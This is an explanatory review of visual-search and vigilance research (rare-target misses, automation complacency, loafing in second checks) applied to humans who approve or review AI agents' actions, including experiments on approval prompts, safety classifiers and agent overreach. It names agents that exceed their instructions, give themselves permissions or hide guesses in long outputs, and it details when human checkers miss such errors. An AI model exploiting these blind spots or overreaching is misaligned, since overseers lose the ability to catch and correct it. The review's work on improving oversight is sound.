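In eye-tracking studies, people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. The background to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that people who miss a rare target often never looked at it before answering. These findings fit the idea of a lower quitting threshold.

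Other misses may happen when a person, after a long run of "nothing here" answers, presses the usual key and realises a moment too late that they saw a target. When experimenters let people correct their previous answer, people caught mistakes of this kind. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct their answers. An "undo" button might therefore help a developer who approves a command too quickly, but not one who never read the dangerous part.

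Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, studied much rarer targets using millions of trials from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players search luggage for any of 78 banned items. Players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. It was only 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

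Unlike the earlier experiments, the game gives each kind of item its own frequency. A player may expect to find something in a bag and still overlook a particular rare item. A checker's catch rate for one kind of error may likewise depend on how often that kind occurs, so a person who regularly stops an agent from editing the wrong file could still miss the one time it uploads a password. However, the rare items may also have been harder to see, which could explain some of the gap between 92% and 27%.

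### Trained screeners and radiologists

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested newly trained screeners, whose job is to find rare targets. The screeners searched several sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth, which had many. Detection improved in the fourth set and stayed better in the last set, when banned objects were rare again, as Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

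The carry-over suggests that what people have recently seen can matter more than the current rate of targets. But the set with many targets was also the only one with feedback after each answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing more targets from the effect of learning which answers were wrong.

The most realistic of these experiments took place in a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in two settings. Half of the mammograms showed a cancer and half were healthy. Over nine months, the researchers inserted them one by one, under fictitious names, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case while reading it. The insertions raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about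 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a test session of about three hours, where the prevalence was 50%.

Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test session. All six test readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So the missed cancers were visible to specialists in the same practice. The result was similar when counting only the six test readers' clinical readings.

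The settings differed in more than prevalence. In the test session, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that nobody's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them more careful in the clinic, which is a reasonable reply to concerns about motivation. The argument is weaker against the possibility that interruptions and competing work, which a test session can remove, affected the results.

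It is less clear that only the criterion changed. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the test session, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. By the standard formulas, the criterion (c) was about 0.44 higher in the clinic, but discriminability (d′) was also lower, at 1.37 compared with 1.79. If d′ had stayed at 1.79 while the catch rate fell to 70%, the false positive rate should have been about 10%. Allowing for unequal spread makes the apparent loss of discriminability larger. However, there were only 50 healthy cases, so the gap between 10% and 20% is about five mammograms. The same pattern could also occur if radiologists searched less of each image in the clinic but were no worse at recognising a cancer they looked at.

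### How far the criterion moves

The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues gives the best overall estimate of the shift. It compares prevalences of 1–30% with those of 40–60% across 29 publications. The average change in criterion had a Hedges' g of −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Hedges' g measures a difference in units of the spread between people, and the negative sign here means a stricter criterion at low prevalence. If criteria follow a bell curve, this shift makes the average person at low prevalence stricter than about 96% of people at medium prevalence.

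The result varied widely between experiments. The researchers expect most future studies to find a g between −3.50 and −0.10, so a similar experiment could find almost no shift. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, perhaps because some small studies with weak results were never published, which would mean the average overstates the effect. The researchers think real differences between experiments are a more likely explanation. They lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

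For discriminability, g was only 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. The analysis measured discriminability with d′, which weakens this evidence of stability. If errors vary more than correct items, as they seem to in baggage images, d′ should rise when people become stricter, so there could be a small real loss even if d′ stays flat.

Experiments with feedback after every answer showed an extra shift of about −0.97, but the confidence interval ran from −1.86 to −0.08, so the true size could be anywhere from trivial to very large. A summary at the end of each block of trials had no detectable effect. All six estimates for these summaries came from one publication, which is too little evidence to conclude that they are harmless.

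Individual experiments that Caruso and colleagues review suggest that feedback can determine whether the prevalence effect appears. People comparing unfamiliar faces missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they got feedback. The same was true of people watching for road hazards. When abnormal blood cells were rare, both novices and experts became stricter about calling a cell abnormal if they got feedback, but neither group did so reliably without it.

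This makes the hospital result harder to explain, since radiologists learn the truth about only some of their cases. Years of practice may have taught them how rare cancer is, so that they didn't need feedback during the study. A developer who has used the same agent for months might likewise know that its commands are usually fine, without being told whether each approval was correct.

Prevalence below 1% also matters for checkers of agent actions, but laboratory data in that range are scarce. Across the meta-analysis, the criterion shift grew roughly linearly, by 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. At that rate, a drop from 2% to 0.2% would add only about 0.1. But the *Airport Scanner* data followed a logarithmic curve, in which each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. The optimal criterion in signal-detection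 theory is also nearly logarithmic at low prevalence. For a d′ of 2 and fixed penalties for misses and false alarms, it rises by 1.25 between 20% and 2%, and by another 1.16 between 2% and 0.2%.

The logarithmic curve seems safer to rely on. Most of the low prevalences in the meta-analysis were between 2% and 5%, so the straight line provides little evidence about a rate ten times lower. If the curve holds, making an already accurate agent more accurate could still noticeably reduce the share of its remaining errors that a checker catches.

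### Lungs, lesions and a missing prevalence effect

In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) found no such drop for rare targets. They showed ten radiologists and ten novices 2,000 images of lungs, each for at most one second. Half the images contained a lesion. The most common lesions were bullae, air pockets that often have no medical importance. Ground-glass nodules, which can be early cancers, were rarer, and clear cancers were rarest.

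| Lesion | Share of images | Missed by novices | Missed by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla | 40% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Ground-glass nodule | 8% | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 11.5% | 1.5% |

Novices missed more of the rarer lesions on average, but the differences weren't statistically significant. With ten people and 40 cancer images each, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect. Radiologists showed the opposite pattern, with significantly fewer misses for the two rare and serious lesions than for the common harmless one.

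Nakashima and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned which lesions matter. They also suggest that people may have been kept from slipping into a habitual "absent" because they had to name the lesion they saw, using a separate key for each, instead of answering only "present" or "absent". The task was also fairly easy, since each lesion had its own shade and was larger than the blood vessels around it.

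The experiment shows that people don't necessarily neglect a rare kind of target, especially when they know it is dangerous. But half the images contained some lesion, so nobody could get used to finding nothing. The result is therefore more reassuring for a checker who sees an agent make frequent small mistakes than for one who approves hundreds of sound commands in a row.

With practice over four sessions, the novices' false alarms fell from 9.0% to 2.0%, while their misses stayed between about 5% and 7%. They were apparently learning what a healthy lung looks like. A new checker might similarly learn to stop querying ordinary commands, and so look more competent, without getting any better at catching bad ones.

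### Watching a machine that usually works

In the search experiments, people had to examine every item themselves. Research on automation complacency studies people who watch for failures while a machine does the job first. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 people perform simplified flight tasks in four half-hour sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. When the system missed a fault, participants were supposed to notice and step in.

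For some people, the system handled a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. People caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Rarity can't explain it, because failures were equally common on average in both conditions. People seem to have relied on the system when its reliability was constant and watched it more closely when its reliability kept changing.

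The effect disappeared in a second experiment, in which 16 people had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures well whether reliability was constant or variable. So the people in the first experiment were able to see the failures, but were spending their attention on the other tasks. By the opportunity-cost account, that is a sensible choice if the system is reliable, though people who miss two-thirds of its failures are probably giving it too little attention.

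Bailey and Scerbo (2007) examined systems that failed much less often. People detected fewer of the failures as reliability went up, especially on the more demanding displays. These conditions are closer to those of someone checking a good agent, but the results are harder to interpret. Raising a system's reliability also makes its failures rarer, so detection could fall because of greater trust, the prevalence effect, or both.

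The comparison between the two 1993 experiments may matter most for people who check agents' actions. A developer who answers approval prompts while writing other code divides attention much like the participants who had to steer and manage fuel as well as watch the gauges. A reviewer with no other task is more like the participants who only watched the gauges. If both checked the same actions with the same planted errors, the results would show whether their catch rates differ as much as the flight experiments suggest.

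### From pictures to commands

Nearly all these tasks require people to spot something, and most allow only a few seconds for it. A trained screener looking for a gun in an X-ray knows roughly what guns look like. A checker judging the branch deletion, by contrast, has to remember what the developer asked for and work out what the command would do. The baggage experiment shows that people's ability to distinguish targets by sight can hold up for an hour, but it doesn't test whether they keep reasoning through consequences for that long.

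The effect of prevalence on the criterion probably carries over better, because it concerns how people act on uncertain evidence and has appeared in tasks as different as comparing faces and classifying blood cells. The size of the shift may not carry over, since a reviewer who can ask the agent for an explanation, or try the command on a copy of the files, can gather more evidence before deciding.

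The arrangement also affects which experiments are relevant. Following an agent live is more like watching Mackworth's clock, because a dangerous step can scroll past while the checker looks away. An approval prompt, like a baggage image, stays on screen until the checker answers, so the bigger risk may be answering too soon. Wolfe describes how people who find one target in a medical image become less likely to report another. A reviewer who finds one bug in a long code change may likewise be more likely to miss a second.

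Agents can also make errors that nobody has thought to look for. Wolfe describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla into five slices of one scan, and only four radiologists reported it. A checker who is looking for deleted files may similarly overlook an agent that gives itself new permissions. A catch rate measured with familiar planted errors could be much higher than the rate for unexpected ones.

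None of these experiments measures how a checker changes over months. The hospital study came closest because it covered nine months of real work, but each radiologist saw only seven or eight of the inserted cases. About four of those were cancers, too few to show whether a particular radiologist was catching fewer by the end.

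## Experiments with a second checker

A person who reviews an agent's actions often knows that a classifier, an automated test or a colleague has already checked them. What the person adds depends on how many errors they catch that the earlier check missed. If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, the second also misses 20% of the errors the first let through, so only 4% of errors get past both. But if the checks tend to miss the same errors, more get through. The share that gets past both is

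m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each check and ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a ρ of 0 the misses are unrelated, and at 1 both checks miss exactly the same errors. For two checks that each miss 20%:

| Correlation between misses | Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Errors past both checks, per 100 | Errors only the second check catches, per 100 |
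|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 100% | 20 | 0 |

Misses can be correlated even if the checkers never influence each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose approval prompts leave out the information needed to recognise one error in ten. Two people who each independently catch eight-ninths of the other errors will each miss 20% of all errors, but both will miss 11%, instead of the 4% expected if all their misses were independent. A third, equally accurate reader of the same prompts would lower the joint miss rate only to about 10%.

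Errors are also rarer for the second checker. If 20 of 10,000 actions are errors and the first checker removes 16, prevalence falls from 0.2% to about 0.04%. A prevalence effect could lower the second checker's catch rate even if the two checkers are equally skilled. If that rate fell to 50%, both checkers would miss 10% of the original errors.

People may also put in less effort when they share a task. Psychologists call this social loafing, and early studies found it in people pulling a rope or clapping together. It tends to be stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when people's contributions duplicate each other. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes the political scientist Scott Sagan's calculation of how loafing could affect safety. In his calculation, a second or third person helps, but larger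 crews eventually do worse than one person. For example, suppose one person catches 90% of errors and each added person lowers everybody's catch rate by 15 percentage points. Two or three people together catch about 94%, four catch 91%, and five catch 83%.

### Two people watching the same system

In parallel checking, two people monitor a system at the same time. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at avoiding errors when working with an automated flight system, but they didn't measure how hard each person checked. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey and colleagues (2013) measured this using a simulated chemical plant. People checked the automation less often when they believed a partner was also checking it, and were more likely to miss its failures. However, people working alone checked so often that there was little room for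 a pair to do better.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey studied 36 people who did mental arithmetic and exchanged coolant while monitoring an automated system. The system made 144 diagnoses over 48 minutes. A person had to click on two readings to verify a diagnosis fully, so the researchers could count actual checks. Some people worked alone, while others were told that a partner was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count.

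People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Counting every diagnosis that at least one member checked, pairs covered 125, which wasn't significantly more than people alone. The researchers concluded that loafing had fully cancelled the benefit of a second person. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion, and pairs did cover 11% more diagnoses. Two people who each checked 112 at random would together have covered about 137, so loafing seems to have removed about half of the possible gain.

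The gap in how much each person checked also grew during the session, as people working alone checked more, perhaps because practice made checking easier, and those with a partner checked slightly less. Together, pairs checked clearly more than one person in the first eight minutes or so, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the end. A short trial of two-person checking could therefore overstate its benefit. The automation never failed in this experiment, so it could measure checking effort but not a catch rate.

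Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, measured missed failures and varied whether people expected feedback on their own performance. People who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. As a team, they did no better than one person. When people sharing the monitoring expected individual feedback after the experiment, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

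A 25% drop in each person's catch rate wouldn't normally cancel the whole benefit of a second checker. If a person catches 80% of failures alone and 60% with a partner, the pair should catch 84%, provided their misses are unrelated. The drop cancels the benefit only if a person alone catches about 89% or more. If people caught less than that, either the partners tended to miss the same failures or the gain was too small for the experiment to detect.

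### Two people checking in turn

In sequential checking, one person finishes before the next begins, as when a colleague reviews code after its author has tested it. The second person may or may not see what the first found. Cymek (2024) tested both arrangements in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, using a task modelled on mammography. People searched 320 noisy images for the letter E, which was easy to confuse with an F. A tenth of the images contained an E. Each image was blurred except inside a small window that people moved over it, so Cymek could measure how much of each image they examined and how long they spent on it.

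In the blinded experiment, with 60 people, neither inspector saw the other's marks. In the nonblinded experiment, with 57, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first. These marks were scripted to correctly identify every target in the first three-quarters of the session and none in the last quarter, imitating a reliable colleague who had become tired or distracted. Only the last quarter therefore shows how many targets a second inspector could find that the first had missed.

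| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Nonblinded: targets found in the last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Nonblinded: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Nonblinded: false marks per person or pair | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Blinded inspectors showed no sign of loafing. They searched about as much of each image as people working alone, spent about as long on it, and didn't differ significantly in individual detection. Everyone got faster over the roughly hour-long session, from 8.8 to 6.9 seconds an image, but the number of targets they found didn't change significantly.

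Pairs found 71% of targets, far more than people working alone. Cymek notes that this was slightly better than the 64% or so expected from two independent people in the solo group. But the people in the pairs had higher individual scores than the solo group, and two independent inspectors with those higher scores should together find about 73%. This suggests that the inspectors' misses were nearly unrelated and that working together brought no special benefit.

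In the nonblinded experiment, second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Detection didn't differ significantly between the three groups either, though with 19 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss in detection. First inspectors, who knew that somebody would see their marks, seem to have worked a little harder than people working alone, but this difference wasn't significant.

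Second inspectors made far fewer false marks. Loafing or the prevalence effect could explain this. By the last quarter, the second inspectors had looked at 240 images without seeing any target that the first inspector had left unmarked, so they had good reason to demand more evidence before adding a mark.

The 67% for nonblinded pairs is somewhat uncertain, because Cymek calculated it by combining the results of people who never exchanged marks. Real first inspectors found 45% of the targets over the whole session, far fewer than the scripted inspector. A second inspector who saw their marks might have worked harder, or might have been misled by the false ones.

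Pairs also took twice as long. In Lijo's model of checking, doubling one person's time reduces misses by as much as adding an independent person. Cymek didn't test whether one person with twice the time would do as well as two. Adding a second person should help more than giving the first more time if the first can't see certain errors or stops searching too soon.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that Kunar and colleagues found pairs missed fewer targets than individuals in a simulated mammogram task. It also cites an experiment by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different type. Splitting the search this way means only one person looks for each type of target, but it lets people concentrate on fewer types.

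### Checking after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the first inspector with a machine. Forty-two students inspected images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others believed they were double-checking boards that an industrial robot arm had already inspected. They had seen the robot appear to photograph some boards, and could hear it moving while they worked. In fact, its marks were scripted to include all 72 defects on the first 240 boards and miss 5 of the 24 on the last 80.

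People checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those 5 defects (66%), compared with 4.2 (85%) for people working alone. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The paper reports a p-value of 0.029, but this appears to come from a one-sided test, and the reported test statistic gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07.

The two groups searched about the same area of each board and took about the same time, which fell from 19 seconds to 11 during the session. They rated their effort similarly. The researchers suggest that people working with the robot kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. In an earlier experiment with an automated assistant, people opened the information they needed to detect an error and still missed it. Review times therefore can't show that someone is checking properly. A developer might spend ten minutes on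 a code change and open every file without thinking much about what the code does.

There are other possible explanations. People working alone had more practice because they had been finding defects for themselves throughout the session. People working with the robot had been through 240 boards without needing to add a mark, which could have produced a prevalence effect.

In the nonblinded letter search, the second inspectors also saw no unmarked targets in the first three-quarters of the images, yet they did about as well in the last quarter as people working alone. One reason could be that their supposed partner's marks disappeared completely, which may have made them suspicious. They examined slightly more of each image in that quarter. The robot still marked 19 of the 24 defects, so people had less reason for suspicion. An agent that occasionally errs among many sound actions is more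 like the robot than the supposed partner. But the two tasks also differed in difficulty, and both samples were small.

Even with the lower catch rate, the robot and a person together found about 98% of the defects over the whole session. They would have found 99% if the person had done as well as people working alone. The lower catch rate more than doubled the number of defects that got through, from about 0.8 to 1.7 in 320 boards. The combination was still much better than a person working without the robot's marks, who found only about 80%.

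### Loafing or reasonable trust

A second checker may be right to do less work, because the first check leaves fewer errors to find. If the first check cuts the share of drafts with an error from 10% to 2%, the best checking time in Lijo's example falls by about two-thirds.

If people are responding to the quality of the first check, they should do less after a good checker than after a poor one. Conte and Jacobs (1997) found this when people checked a document for errors. People who followed a highly reliable reviewer spent less time and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable one did not. In Bertović's (2016) ultrasonic inspection experiments, telling people that the first inspector was highly experienced did not change how many flaws they found. The supposed expert had found only 66% of the flaws, and people seem to have judged the inspector by that result instead of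 the description. Some studies have found that people work harder to compensate for a weak partner.

Expecting individual feedback restored people's checking in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, even though it gave them no reason to think their partner was less reliable. Trust in the partner therefore doesn't explain the effect, which is the best evidence that accountability also matters. The effect also fits the cost-based models, if people weigh mainly the consequences they would bear themselves.

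Second checkers who do less checking don't necessarily put more effort into their other work. In two experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022), people had to check chemicals while doing other tasks. Second checkers who saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner did much less checking, but didn't put more effort into the task for which they alone were responsible. They may have used the time to rest. When second checkers couldn't see their partner's ratings, neither checker loafed.

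People checking in turn kept up their effort when they couldn't see each other's results, but people watching a system together did not, and the reason isn't clear. Doing several tasks at once can't be the whole explanation, since the 2022 experiments also involved other tasks. In the parallel experiment with 36 people, the partners met beforehand and sat next to each other, and the automation never failed. The contact between partners or the lack of failures could have made another check seem less necessary.

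Hiding the first verdict is therefore a reasonable precaution, but these experiments don't show that it always improves the combined result. Seeing the first checker's marks can save time and may reduce false queries. It also makes it harder for the second checker to disagree if the first is senior, or if the second checker forms expectations from the marks.

### Second checks in nuclear plants

People who assess the safety of a nuclear plant have to estimate how often its staff will fail, including the staff who check other people's work. Swain and Guttmann's widely used *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Sandia National Labs, 1983) sets out methods for quantifying human error as part of a wider risk calculation. The resulting probabilities can depend heavily on an expert's judgement of how similar two tasks are, even when they look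 like measurements.

There was still little evidence to replace that judgement 35 years later. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, reviewed second checks in high-hazard industries and found no evidence on whether the methods used in nuclear plants achieve the reliability the plants need. They distinguish peer checking, where two people work together at the same place and time, from independent verification, where the second person checks separately and later. A risk calculation that treats peer checking as independent could greatly overstate its benefit.

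Watson and Sides also helped review checking at a British nuclear operator. Two-person checks there had become a superficial routine, and some staff assumed that somebody else would spot any errors. Checkers were sometimes reluctant to question a more senior colleague. Once staff saw two-person checks as a formality, they also took independent verification less seriously.

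## Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 people approved a coding agent's actions one prompt at a time. They were paid testers, recruited by a research vendor, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that decides what an agent may do in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

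The sample is large enough that sampling error in the human figure should be only about two percentage points either way. The experiment's design raises more serious doubts.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment to explain why the classifier was about to become the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands or give the number of different ones. If they were mostly kinds the classifier was built to block, the comparison makes it look better than it is. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that, in the company's own benchmarks, the classifier missed 17% of real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of real traffic. A catch rate of 83% would still be six times the testers' rate.

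The testers also had little to lose. Developers whose own projects are at risk have a reason to read a delete command carefully, whereas people working in a test environment may reasonably think it doesn't matter if the files disappear. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too low for real work. It could also be too high, because people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to catch than one that is wrong only because the developer meant something else. The lack of stakes probably matters more, but the experiment can't settle this.

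The announcement gives no false query rate for the testers, so their d′ is unknown. In real use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused sound commands at that rate, which is only a guess, their d′ would be low, at about 0.8. If they almost never refused sound commands, their d′ would be higher, and the low catch rate would be due more to a strict criterion.

People who expect dangerous commands seem to do much better. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players of a browser game approved or denied an agent's commands and missed about a third of the threats over 40,000 plays. This is weak evidence because the commands were different, the players chose to take part, and they knew the game was about spotting threats. Still, it suggests that people could have caught many of the 910 commands that got past Anthropic's testers.

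It was also hard to decide what counted as an error in the game. One disputed prompt was a request to read a shell configuration file, which is harmless on many computers but exposes passwords or access keys if the owner keeps them there. scalex.dev concedes that several prompts were ambiguous because the player couldn't see the set-up. A developer would know more about their own computer's set-up than a player does, though the prompt might not remind them of it.

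### What the person would add to the classifier

The published counts show how often the testers and the classifier caught the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
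| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 137 (about 15%) of the 937 commands that the classifier also caught, but only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 that it missed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of those 116. The correlation between the two sets of misses is only about 0.09, but it removes more than 60% of the catches that an independent checker with the same catch rate would have added to the classifier's. The proportional loss is large because that checker would have added so few.

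Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. In the running example of 10,000 actions with 20 errors, a classifier this good would miss about 2.2 errors, and a person who caught 5% of those would stop about 0.11. At that rate, the person would stop one extra error for every 88,000 actions, which would take some 120 hours to read at five seconds a prompt.

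This calculation gives only a rough indication of marginal yield, because nobody in the experiment reviewed actions that the classifier had already passed. A real second-line checker would know that software had approved the action, and would see errors about one-ninth as often as a checker working before the classifier. Either difference could lower the catch rate further. However, a queue of the few actions flagged because the classifier was unsure would probably contain a larger share of errors.

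Six catches are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the 116 missed commands were independent cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If many of them were copies of one or two commands, the range would be wider, because the result would mostly reflect how hard those particular commands were to recognise.

### Early and late in a session

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence so far that a person approving an agent's actions catches less as a session goes on. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session, or how many testers reached 50 prompts.

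If testers past 50 prompts caught 5% and no group caught more than 17%, then at most about 28% of testers, or around 300 people, can have been in that late group. A larger share would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. A group of 300 would have caught about 15 commands in total. If the group was 100 people, the 5% rate is based on about five catches.

Placing the dangerous command at a random position matters because people who reach 50 prompts may differ from those who don't. Someone who approves everything at a glance gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads them. If the dangerous command tended to come late for quick approvers and early for careful readers, the catch rate would be lower at high prompt counts even if nobody's attention changed.

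Even if the dangerous command appeared at a random position, fatigue might not explain the fall in detection. Everybody who saw the command late had just approved a long run of prompts with nothing planted in them, and may have come to expect fewer errors. A checker with a d′ of 2 who follows the best criterion would go from catching 17% of errors to catching 5% if they came to believe errors were about four times rarer than they first thought. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give some people a break after 50 prompts without telling them anything new about how common errors were.

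The decline also accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, since testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 if the catch rate had stayed at 17%. Most testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it too. Limiting people to short sessions would therefore have prevented few of the misses in this experiment.

### When errors are common

People check agents more successfully in experiments where errors are frequent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 everyday actions, such as spending money, sending messages and deleting things, and 7 of them went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some relied on a language model to review the actions, and some wrote standing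 rules to allow, ask about or forbid each category of action.

The 35 rule-writers stopped 97 of 245 excessive actions (7 per person), or about 40%. That rate was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action themselves (around 60%) and about 14 points lower than with the model as reviewer. Participants in all three groups let the agent complete most of the necessary actions, so they weren't simply refusing everything.

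Writing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 a person, but the rule-writers checked the remaining prompts less well than people who approved every action. This suggests that the number of interruptions isn't the main trouble with approving every action. Most of the rules were set to "ask", which sent the decision back to the rule-writers. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, they approved 133 themselves, and only 15 ran automatically. Yan compared whole designs, so it isn't clear why the rule-writers were more lenient. They may have felt that a prompt raised by their own rule was already under control. Even 18 prompts is a light load, so the result is weak evidence about people who would otherwise face hundreds.

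Two other experiments had people check finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to build six small functions with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect, which means that the code was wrong but still passed the automatic tests. In the other two, the code failed the tests visibly. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. (One attempt had no usable result.)

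*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies. In the last, 12 employees of a large technology firm judged answers that a web-browsing agent had found for them. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong. The published averages imply that together they rejected 26 of the 48 wrong answers.

| Study | What people checked | Share of items with an error | Errors caught |
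|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approval prompts during coding | One prompt per session | 14% |
| Yan, approving each action | Everyday actions by an assistant | 39% | about 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that had passed its tests | 50% | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Answers found on the web | 50% | 54% |

The lowest catch rate goes with the rarest errors, as the prevalence effect would predict. But the rows also differ in almost everything else, including the people, the time they spent on each item and the difficulty of the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of defects that participants repaired ranged from 1 of 12 in one task to 9 of 12 in another, a wider range than in the whole table. None of these researchers varied prevalence while keeping the errors the same.

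In the lower rows, half the items were faulty, so no long run of sound items could have made people less careful, yet they still missed about half of the errors. Making errors more common might therefore raise a checker's catch rate but still leave it far below 100%.

### Why people accept faulty work

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded what participants did before they accepted or repaired the code, so they could see where each check failed. One task was to add up a gym member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

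| Stage reached | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Participant did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| A check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired another two defects without a targeted test, bringing the total repaired to 28. Four more participants recognised a defect but failed to repair it. If participants had only needed to stop faulty code, they would have caught 32 of the 71, or 45%.

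Few of the 43 failures seem to be due to laziness, since in only 6 did the participant rely on the required tests alone. In 23, the participant made a general check, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 5, they looked into a plausible risk that wasn't the real one, and in another 5 they misread evidence that was on the screen. Participants who repaired the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't, but part of this difference must be the time the repair took. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Using clicks and keystrokes to measure diligence could therefore rank the participants who failed above those who succeeded.

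Participants' confidence also didn't indicate whether they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they handed over code with the defect still in it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Among 16 people who repaired one silent defect and missed the other, 10 said they had been more thorough on the one they repaired. But they answered after the task, so finding the bug may have made them feel they had been more thorough.

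In the web-browsing studies, people also accepted bad work because the agent's method looked sensible. In the first study, 12 people ran several tasks at once, and 16 of their 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets to an aquarium. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. An agent's guess in the middle of a long calculation is easy to overlook if every step sounds reasonable.

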